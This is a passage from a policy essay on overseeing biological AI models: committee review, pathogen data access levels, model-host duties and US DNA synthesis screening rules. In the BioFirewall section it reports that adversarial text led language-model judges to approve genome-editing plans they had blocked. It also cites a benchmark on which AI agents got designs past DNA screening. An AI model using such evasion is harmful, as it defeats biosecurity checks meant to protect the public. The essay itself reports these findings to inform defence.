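The penalty is big enough to get any administrator's attention, since a large medical school could lose hundreds of millions of dollars if an agency cut off its life-science funding. But its size might also make an agency hesitate to stop a university's cancer research over a file that one lab posted too early. The CITI Program notes that the penalties are not automatic. For most violations, withholding the lab's next payment would be a more credible threat.

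Administrators may also become too cautious. They share the blame if a release goes wrong and get little credit for a useful model, so when in doubt they have a reason to refuse or ask for another document. The professor could appeal to a funder that wanted the research done, but only if the rules provided for an appeal.

### What committees would struggle with

Few biosafety committees know much about AI. Under the July policy, the five members of a university's committee need expertise in life science but not in machine learning. The independent federal body will include specialists in fields including microbiology, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. Machine learning isn't listed, although the body can add other relevant areas. A committee without machine learning expertise could judge whether a virus experiment was dangerous, but might not know what to ask about a model's training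 data or how easily someone could fine-tune it.

Adding one machine-learning expert wouldn't completely solve the problem, because most committees would see too few models to get good at judging them. At the rate in Epoch AI's survey, developers publish roughly 800 models a year. If the screening questions flagged one in ten, there would be about 80 a year worldwide, or less than one each for several hundred universities. Committees would see more at the proposal stage, since some projects never produce a published model, but a typical committee would still be reviewing its first or second case.

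Committees would probably also disagree with one another. MITRE (2023), a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, reported that researchers and reviewers could interpret overlapping terms in the older pathogen policies inconsistently. It said the dual-use policy of the time had clear criteria for which agents and experiments were covered. The July policy combines the rules into one document but replaces the lists of agents and experiments with judgement. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will make the rules less clear.

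Committees would find it even harder to judge models consistently. The lenient and strict assessors of the university group's model were both competent, and they could easily sit on committees at different universities. The group's answer would then depend on where the professor worked. A professor with a choice of partners might also let the university with the more lenient committee lead the project.

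After the university finishes its own assessment, the independent body aims to give its advice within 90 days of receiving the documents. The whole review could easily take five months, even for a model that trains in a day. Scientists can tolerate this delay at the grant stage, because they are already waiting for the funder's decision. The same wait just before publication would be much harder on a doctoral student. The committee should therefore agree in advance which test results allow immediate release, and meet again only if the model fails the tests.

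A shared panel would make reviews more expert and consistent. The government has already chosen a single body to review the pathogen projects that most need it, and universities often let an outside board review a human-subject study. One national panel could handle perhaps a few dozen models a year and would soon have reviewed more than any university committee. The university would still collect the statements, keep the files and make sure that researchers followed the plan. The main risk is that a backlog at the panel would delay everyone.

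The National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), include a diagram that arranges such research by how much concern it raises and what obligations go with it. A shared panel would need a similar diagram with real examples, so that a professor could see roughly where her project belonged before she applied.

### Other funders and the people they miss

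European funders ask broader questions. In 2005, two British research councils (for biology and for medicine) and Wellcome, a charitable foundation, agreed to have applicants and reviewers consider whether proposed research could be misused. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, fill in self-assessments on ethics and security, which cover AI and possible misuse of results. The European Commission can then call for a closer review and add conditions to the grant. Because these questions are not limited to listed pathogens or laboratory work, they can cover a biological model without a rule change. But applicants decide what counts as misuse, and a modeller who has never thought about biosecurity may honestly report no potential for it.

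A funder's conditions apply only to those who take its money. The July policy defines a research institution broadly enough to include companies, so if the startup accepted a federal life-science grant, its laboratory work would be covered. If it relies on venture capital and customers' fees, the government only "strongly" encourages it to adopt similar oversight and warns that failing to do so could affect future funding. According to the policy, stopping dangerous research at all American organisations would take further legislation.

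Privately funded research at a university is easier to oversee. An institution with federal life-science funding must look for potentially dangerous projects funded by others and report them every year. Some universities have gone further on their own. The University of California's *Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025) applied to all relevant research, whoever funded it, and took effect four days before the executive order. Its definition covers research that could provide knowledge or technologies open to serious misuse, which could reasonably include a model. A university could therefore review every biological model its staff release, even if no funder asked it to.

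American funders mostly have no control over foreign labs that don't want American money. If one partner in an international project is on the list of entities of concern, the July policy can cut off federal funding for its share of the work, even when that work is purely computational. Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* reports that the executive order gave China as an example of a country of concern. The result is odd for biosecurity, because an American agency couldn't fund a lab in a listed country to model detergent enzymes but could fund one in Boston to build a highly capable model of dangerous viruses, as long as nobody there made the viruses.

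The volunteers have no grant that a funder could withdraw and no institution to keep their records. If a volunteer works at a university, the university might claim authority over work done on its computers, but probably not over a hobby project done at home with donated computing time.

### The protein designers' commitments

Norms among scientists can in principle reach people who have no funder. In March 2024, a group of protein designers published voluntary commitments called Responsible AI x Biodesign. More than 90 scientists signed initially, and Rivera counted 186 signatories by April 2025. The signatories promised not to do research likely to cause overall harm, to help assess the risks of AI tools and to raise concerns about dangerous practices. They also promised to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders for hazards, and to support better screening.

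The promise about where labs buy DNA is the most concrete, because invoices show the supplier. A promise not to do research that causes overall harm is much harder to check, since scientists presumably don't start projects they think are harmful. The signatories did not agree to keep hazardous models private or to let outsiders decide whether to release them.

There is little public evidence on whether signatories have kept these promises. Few models in Epoch's survey had safeguards, but this doesn't show that signatories broke their word, because most models need no safeguards and most developers never signed. A fairer test would check only whether signatories' models that involve pathogens had been assessed for risk before release. Developers could report this in one sentence in each paper.

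The commitments probably do the most good among people who already want to behave responsibly. A young scientist who sees famous names among the signatories may think about misuse for the first time, and a lab that has promised to buy from screened suppliers has a reason to turn down a cheaper, unscreened one. But signatories who ignore the commitments lose nothing except perhaps their colleagues' good opinion.

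### Whether the duty should be mandatory

Bloomfield and colleagues argued in 2024 that voluntary assessment is welcome but not enough, and that governments should require testing for a narrow class of advanced biological models. The case for this depends largely on incentives. A developer who delays a release to test carefully is at a disadvantage when a less careful rival publishes first. A rule that applies to both removes that disadvantage. It also covers developers who haven't heard of the problem, which matters because so few in the field report having considered it.

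The protein designers object that a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, which suggests putting mandatory controls at the point of making it. The July 2026 policy applies controls at nearly the same point, since it leaves computational design alone until a proposal includes plans to make the result.

There is a good practical argument for starting review at the laboratory stage. Making an agent takes materials, equipment and a place to work, all of which an inspector can examine. A rule at that stage also exempts the thousands of designs that are never made. Reviewing laboratory work would be enough if every dangerous design had to be made in a federally funded American laboratory, but one could be made elsewhere.

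But once the university group posts its model's weights, people elsewhere can use them to make something. The group's committee can supervise experiments at the university but has no influence over those in an outside laboratory, which may have no federal funding and no committee of its own. The designers' argument shows that a model is not dangerous by itself, but not that a later check will catch the person who misuses it. It also assumes that making and testing designs will stay difficult.

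Bloomfield and colleagues would leave the great majority of models alone, and a protein designer who works on enzymes would have no new duties under their proposal. The dispute is over a small number of open models trained on unusual pathogen data. The case for mandatory review is stronger for these models, because a mistake at release is permanent and nobody can apply a later check to everyone who has the weights.

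Without a new law, funders could start by requiring the data statement in every grant for a biological model, and a review before release for the few models that need one. They could also add the promise about DNA suppliers to their grant terms, so that breaking it would have consequences. This would cover much of the academic field in participating countries. It would not cover the volunteers, or the startup if it takes no grants, although they still need training data and a website to host their weights.

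## Duties on data repositories, model hosts and DNA synthesis companies

The volunteers have no employer or funder that a regulator could pressure. But they had to get training data from somewhere and post the weights somewhere, and anyone who wants to make what a model designs will usually have to buy DNA. Data repositories, model hosts and DNA synthesis companies have addresses and staff, so a regulator can reach them, and they can refuse a request without knowing who built the model.

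### Five levels of pathogen data

When a repository restricts virus data, it affects every model that anyone might train on that data, whereas a developer who leaves the data out of training weakens only its own model. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) took up this idea in *Science* in February. A technical companion, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort data by what a model could learn from it.

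| Level | What a model could learn | Examples of data | Who gets access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Nearly all biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Virus genomes, protein sequences and structures | Users admitted through managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
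| BDL-2 | Host range, stability outside a host and similar traits, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Sequences labelled with measured functions | Users with an accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks in the data |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion or drug resistance, for families likely to infect humans | Laboratory measurements of these traits | Users with an approved purpose | A secure environment that the data never leaves |
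| BDL-4 | How variants become worse than known strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Measurements on variants with enhanced traits | Users screened in advance | The same environment, with stricter identity checks and tracking |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would run their code on a locked-down server that holds the data, and someone would check the results before anything left. Researchers in England already study health records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY, though not to train large AI models. These data controls would also affect the release of model weights. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar users from exporting the weights of models trained on high-hazard data, but they also describe safety evaluations that a model would have to pass before its weights could be exported.

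If the university group's 300 measurements on a cold virus reveal how mutations help it evade immunity, they fit BDL-3, because the virus infects humans. But some colds are caused by coronaviruses, the family that includes the virus behind COVID-19. The definition of BDL-4 covers variants worse than known strains, while its list of examples includes measurements of immune evasion from any family with pandemic potential. A careful reader could therefore put the same data at either level. Bloomfield and colleagues call the data types preliminary and say that regulators would still have to specify the virus families and the quantities of data.

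After a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed a general call for controls on data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that they had endorsed the framework, but they did not endorse its five levels.

### How much a model depends on its data

The case for restricting data is that a model can't easily learn about viruses without it. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies also expect biological AI tools to keep learning patterns from large datasets. ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse on viruses after their developers removed virus data. Some of the researchers behind the BDL proposal then fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans. Compared with the original, the fine-tuned model predicted other human-virus sequences with less uncertainty and was better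 at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

These results are good evidence that the data matters, but weaker evidence for the proposal, which covers only newly created data. Public databases already hold millions of virus sequences. If the BDL rules had been in force when those researchers fine-tuned Evo 2, someone could still have done the same with sequences that were already public.

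Bloomfield and colleagues expect measurements of what viruses do to matter more than sequences. How well a virus spreads and how ill it makes people are hard to work out from its genome alone and expensive to measure. New measurements could therefore add information that existing data lacks, even though many measurements are already public. They concede that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models get good enough at generalising from sequences, the levels would need revising.

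Restricting new data therefore makes little sense at BDL-1, where one more genome adds almost nothing to what anyone can download, and much more sense at the upper levels. Restricting data would also help open developers, because there is less reason to stop a university from releasing a model if the measurements needed to make it dangerous are hard to get.

### Who would decide, and who would lose access

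Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. A project's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board or its delegates would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

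These rules would bind every scientist in the country, including those without federal funding. Bloomfield and colleagues also want the rules to be objective enough that committees rarely need to use judgement. They point to NIH's committees for human genetic data, which can take months to answer a request and whose refusals are hard to appeal. If Congress is slow to act, NIH could write a first version for the scientists it funds.

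Outbreaks are the hardest case. Scientists need to share data on a new virus within days, and Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. Somebody has to decide when an outbreak counts as significant, and sharing may help most in the first few weeks, when the answer is least clear. A committee that meets monthly would be too slow. It would be better to lift the restrictions automatically when a health authority declares an emergency, and to let a named official lift them sooner.

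Lifting the restrictions also can't be undone because, as Axios pointed out, nobody can recall data once it is on the open web. Each serious outbreak would therefore add to the public data about the kind of virus that most concerns biosecurity experts. Faster vaccines probably justify this, but it means the restrictions would work best for viruses that aren't currently making many people ill.

Poorer institutions could lose access even if nobody intends to exclude them. A trusted research environment with enough computing power to train AI models is expensive, and most academics lack the specialised hardware for some of the proposed controls. One control identifies people by how they type and move a cursor, but it needs months of data on each user, so it would be little help with a visiting scientist. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform whose running costs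 users could cover through fees. A public-health laboratory in another country might supply the virus samples but be unable to afford to analyse the results.

A repository also can't restrict access to data it doesn't hold. If a laboratory abroad posts similar measurements without restriction, the volunteers can use those. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

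### Model hosts

A hosting site such as Hugging Face or GitHub has access to the files, the account that uploaded them and any description the uploader wrote. It can decline to publish a model, restrict who downloads it, or take it down. It cannot determine from the weights alone what data a model was trained on, and it doesn't monitor how people use the copies they download.

Hugging Face normally lets uploaders choose whether users must register to get a model, a requirement known as gating. A professor who wants to know who has her model can turn gating on and approve requests automatically or one at a time. But gating doesn't restrict access to models from volunteers who want everyone to have them, because the volunteers can leave it off.

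The EU AI Act's duties on providers don't apply to a site that only hosts a model, but a legislator could give hosts a smaller duty. When someone uploads a biological model, the host could ask them the rough filter's three questions. If all three answers were "no", the host would release the model at once; otherwise, it would keep the files private until the uploader added a test result or a reviewer looked at the model.

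The site could not easily catch a false answer, but it could close the account of someone who lied. An honest volunteer who had never considered misuse would at least have to think about it. Delaying publication for the check would also let the site act before there are any copies, whereas a takedown comes after an unknown number of people have downloaded the files.

A late takedown still has some value because it removes the model from search results and breaks software that fetches the weights automatically. Many people who build on a model use whatever the main site offers and won't search for a deleted version, but someone planning an attack has more reason to search. On GitHub, users can copy a public repository to their own accounts, and those copies normally remain if the owner deletes the original. People can also pass weights directly to one another without a host.

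Foreign sites limit what both measures can achieve. A U.S. regulator can order an American company to remove a file but can only ask a company in a country without such a rule. Strict rules on the largest sites might also push the more worrying models to smaller sites that keep poorer records, which is a reason to limit the duty to the few models that a filter picks out.

Commercial platforms that run biological models for paying customers are in the same position as a developer with an API, so a law could reasonably give them the same duties to check users and monitor requests. But if the volunteers who built a model have also posted its weights for download, a customer whom the platform turns away can run the model elsewhere.

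### Screening a design before anyone orders it

A platform could also check designs as users make them. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes open-source software that sits between an AI agent and its tools. The software examines a plan for editing a human genome and allows it, refuses it or flags it for a person to review. It considers what DNA the plan would insert and where, the type of edit, the size of the change, and whether children could inherit it.

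These are mostly hazards to patients. In early gene-therapy trials, for example, some inserted DNA switched on a nearby gene and contributed to leukaemia. A DNA company can't spot that risk because an order doesn't show where in the genome the DNA will go. Ali and colleagues leave pathogen sequences to the DNA companies, so BioFirewall would not assess a design for a more transmissible virus.

The tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous sequences. A classifier for the inserted DNA caught 72% of the toxin stand-ins (the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 89%) and wrongly flagged about 1.1% of other harmless sequences. The released screen uses a simpler method instead of this classifier. The location check did only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.605 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

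The software refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but the researchers had generated all of them from three templates. If the software wrongly refuses a proportion p of such plans, the chance of seeing no refusals among n independent plans is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 1% if all 288 plans count as independent, and 63% if only the three templates do. Ali and colleagues report both figures, and the 63% figure is a good reason not to rely on the 1% figure.

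Ali and colleagues found that adversarial text could make the open-weight language models they tested as judges approve plans the models had previously blocked. The rule-based screen's verdict did not change, because it ignores free text. They did not test the software that turns a user's request into a structured plan, and a mistake there could hide a hazard from the screen. A host could run this type of screen on its own servers and require every user to go through it, but someone who downloads an open model can leave the screen out.

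### Why developers favour DNA screening

DNA synthesis turns a design into a physical molecule, and a DNA synthesis company can screen an order without knowing whether the design came from a frontier model, a volunteer project or a textbook. The company compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

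In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for US legislation to require nucleic acid synthesis screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of DNA companies signed too. In the letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, the signatories also call for record-keeping, arguing that people are less likely to misuse an order if they know it can be traced.

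AI companies have an obvious reason to favor this checkpoint. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* observes that it mainly burdens DNA companies and places little burden on AI development. The DNA companies that signed have a commercial interest too. Gammack, who heads a company that screens its orders, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a competitor that skips the checks may win the sale. These interests don't make the signatories wrong. The argument for screening is even stronger for small developers of biological models than for Anthropic, because small developers can't filter requests or recall weights.

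### The law on screening in late 2026

Screening of DNA synthesis orders began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. Private groups had developed screening software by the mid-2000s. In April 2024, the White House released a framework that would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement, which arrived fifteen months after the order's deadline.

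The new policy, issued on 5 November 2026, takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the main requirements:

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Anyone with federal life-science funding, including subcontracted recipients | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers |
| Certified suppliers | Screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (DNA or RNA letters), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years |
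| Makers of benchtop machines | Build machines that refuse any job a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers |

A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. This policy would affect the university group far more than the July policy on high-risk research, which mostly exempts the group's computational work, because the group has to check the supplier if it orders DNA to test its predictions.

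Companies, private laboratories and individuals without federal funding have no such duty. A supplier that sells to customers with and without federal funding may screen them all, but according to NTI it is not required to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy says agencies should encourage screening of all orders but does not specify how. A later administration could change the policy without asking Congress.

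*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting, collects the reactions of American biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the 50-nucleotide minimum left a gap, and expected universities' biosafety officers to have a heavy workload. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to take back old machines but doesn't require it.

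Congress could extend screening to every supplier. S. 3741, introduced in January, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). That bill and a House bill, H.R. 10197, were still pending on 12 November. NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in 2027. California's Assembly Bill 1864 sought similar rules for the state. Gammack welcomed the bill but warned that buyers could easily avoid a patchwork of state laws.

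The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in 2024, and the European Commission included screening requirements in its proposed Biotech Act. Neither step by itself binds suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares these initiatives and one in New Zealand with the American effort. She argues that access to the American market may spread screening faster than diplomacy, because foreign companies that want American customers have to meet American conditions.

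Her argument only partly applies to the November policy. Foreign suppliers need certification to sell to federally funded laboratories, which are probably valuable customers, but suppliers that don't want those orders can ignore the policy. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34%, measured by number of companies rather than the amount of DNA they make. It calls for the United States and China to discuss screening in their talks on AI.

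### What screening misses

Under the 2024 framework, suppliers compared each 200-nucleotide stretch of an order with known sequences of concern, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. This works well when an order closely resembles one of those sequences, but less well for proteins that AI has redesigned to do the same job with a different sequence. Four DNA companies helped Microsoft's researchers repair this weakness.

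The repair could not be permanent, because design tools keep changing. Ali and colleagues cite a later benchmark, ABC-Bench, on which AI agents outperformed the median expert at several tasks, including getting designs past screening. The obvious answer is to judge a sequence by what it does. The 2024 framework was due to move towards this on 13 October 2026, but eleven days beforehand Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. The November policy now makes NIST responsible for defining sequences of concern.

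Judging function is difficult because the tools that predict what a protein will do in a human body make mistakes. A supplier with thousands of orders a week can't handle many false alarms, but failing to flag a dangerous order could be disastrous. Publishing the exact test would help small suppliers comply, but also help people who want to evade it.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, accepts that screening gene-length orders alone is no longer enough, because scientists have become better at assembling DNA from short pieces. It calls for screening methods that work on shorter fragments and better controls on benchtop machines. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing those machines. They have spent years promoting screening, so their admission that it may prove less robust than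 they had hoped deserves some weight.

By 2030, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Even if the field met both goals, some suppliers would still let a dangerous order through. Sentinel Bio would address this by keeping buyers unsure which suppliers those are. That may deter someone who fears being reported, but it isn't much protection against a buyer willing to risk a refusal.

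Some routes to harm don't involve ordering DNA. Gronvall points out that biologists have many ways to alter DNA they already have. Chemists also make toxic chemicals without DNA, so developers of models that design small molecules can't cite DNA screening as the safeguard that makes open release safe.

### One volunteer model across borders

Suppose the volunteers live in Canada, Poland and Brazil. They fine-tune an open DNA model to predict how mutations affect coronaviruses. Their first version uses old public measurements, which the BDL proposal would not restrict. To improve it, they want a new dataset from an American laboratory. If Congress had adopted the proposal, the repository would require an accredited identity and an approved purpose, so the pseudonymous coordinator would not get access.

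This is the most enforceable duty in the chain, because the American repository only has to withhold the data. It doesn't have to find the volunteers or win the cooperation of a foreign court. But as of December 2026 the duty remains a proposal, and if a Brazilian laboratory has posted a similar dataset, the volunteers will use that instead.

The volunteers then upload the weights to an American site. A law could make the site hold the files until someone reviews them, and the site would have to comply wherever the volunteers lived. They might wait for the review or move to a site in a country without such a rule. If the American site had already published the model, the site could remove it, but copies in other countries would remain. An authority could in principle pursue the Polish contributor under EU law, but it would need to know who he was and show that the Act covers the model, and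 both are doubtful.

A year later, three people use the model to choose altered virus proteins and order the DNA. The first works at an American university with federal grants. From October 2027 she must use a certified supplier, which will screen her order and keep a record, and her university risks its funding if she goes elsewhere. The second works at an American startup with private investors. A responsible supplier will probably screen his order too, but he can choose a supplier that doesn't. The third lives abroad, where screening depends on local law and on whether the supplier wants American grantees as customers.

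If S. 3741 passed, the startup's supplier would also have to screen orders. The law might still not cover the foreign supplier, although NTI wants the final version to apply to every supplier in the American market, whether the customer is American or foreign. The police could use a supplier's records to trace a suspicious order to the person who placed it. But the records might not show which model had suggested the sequence, and the volunteers might never learn that anyone had used their model.
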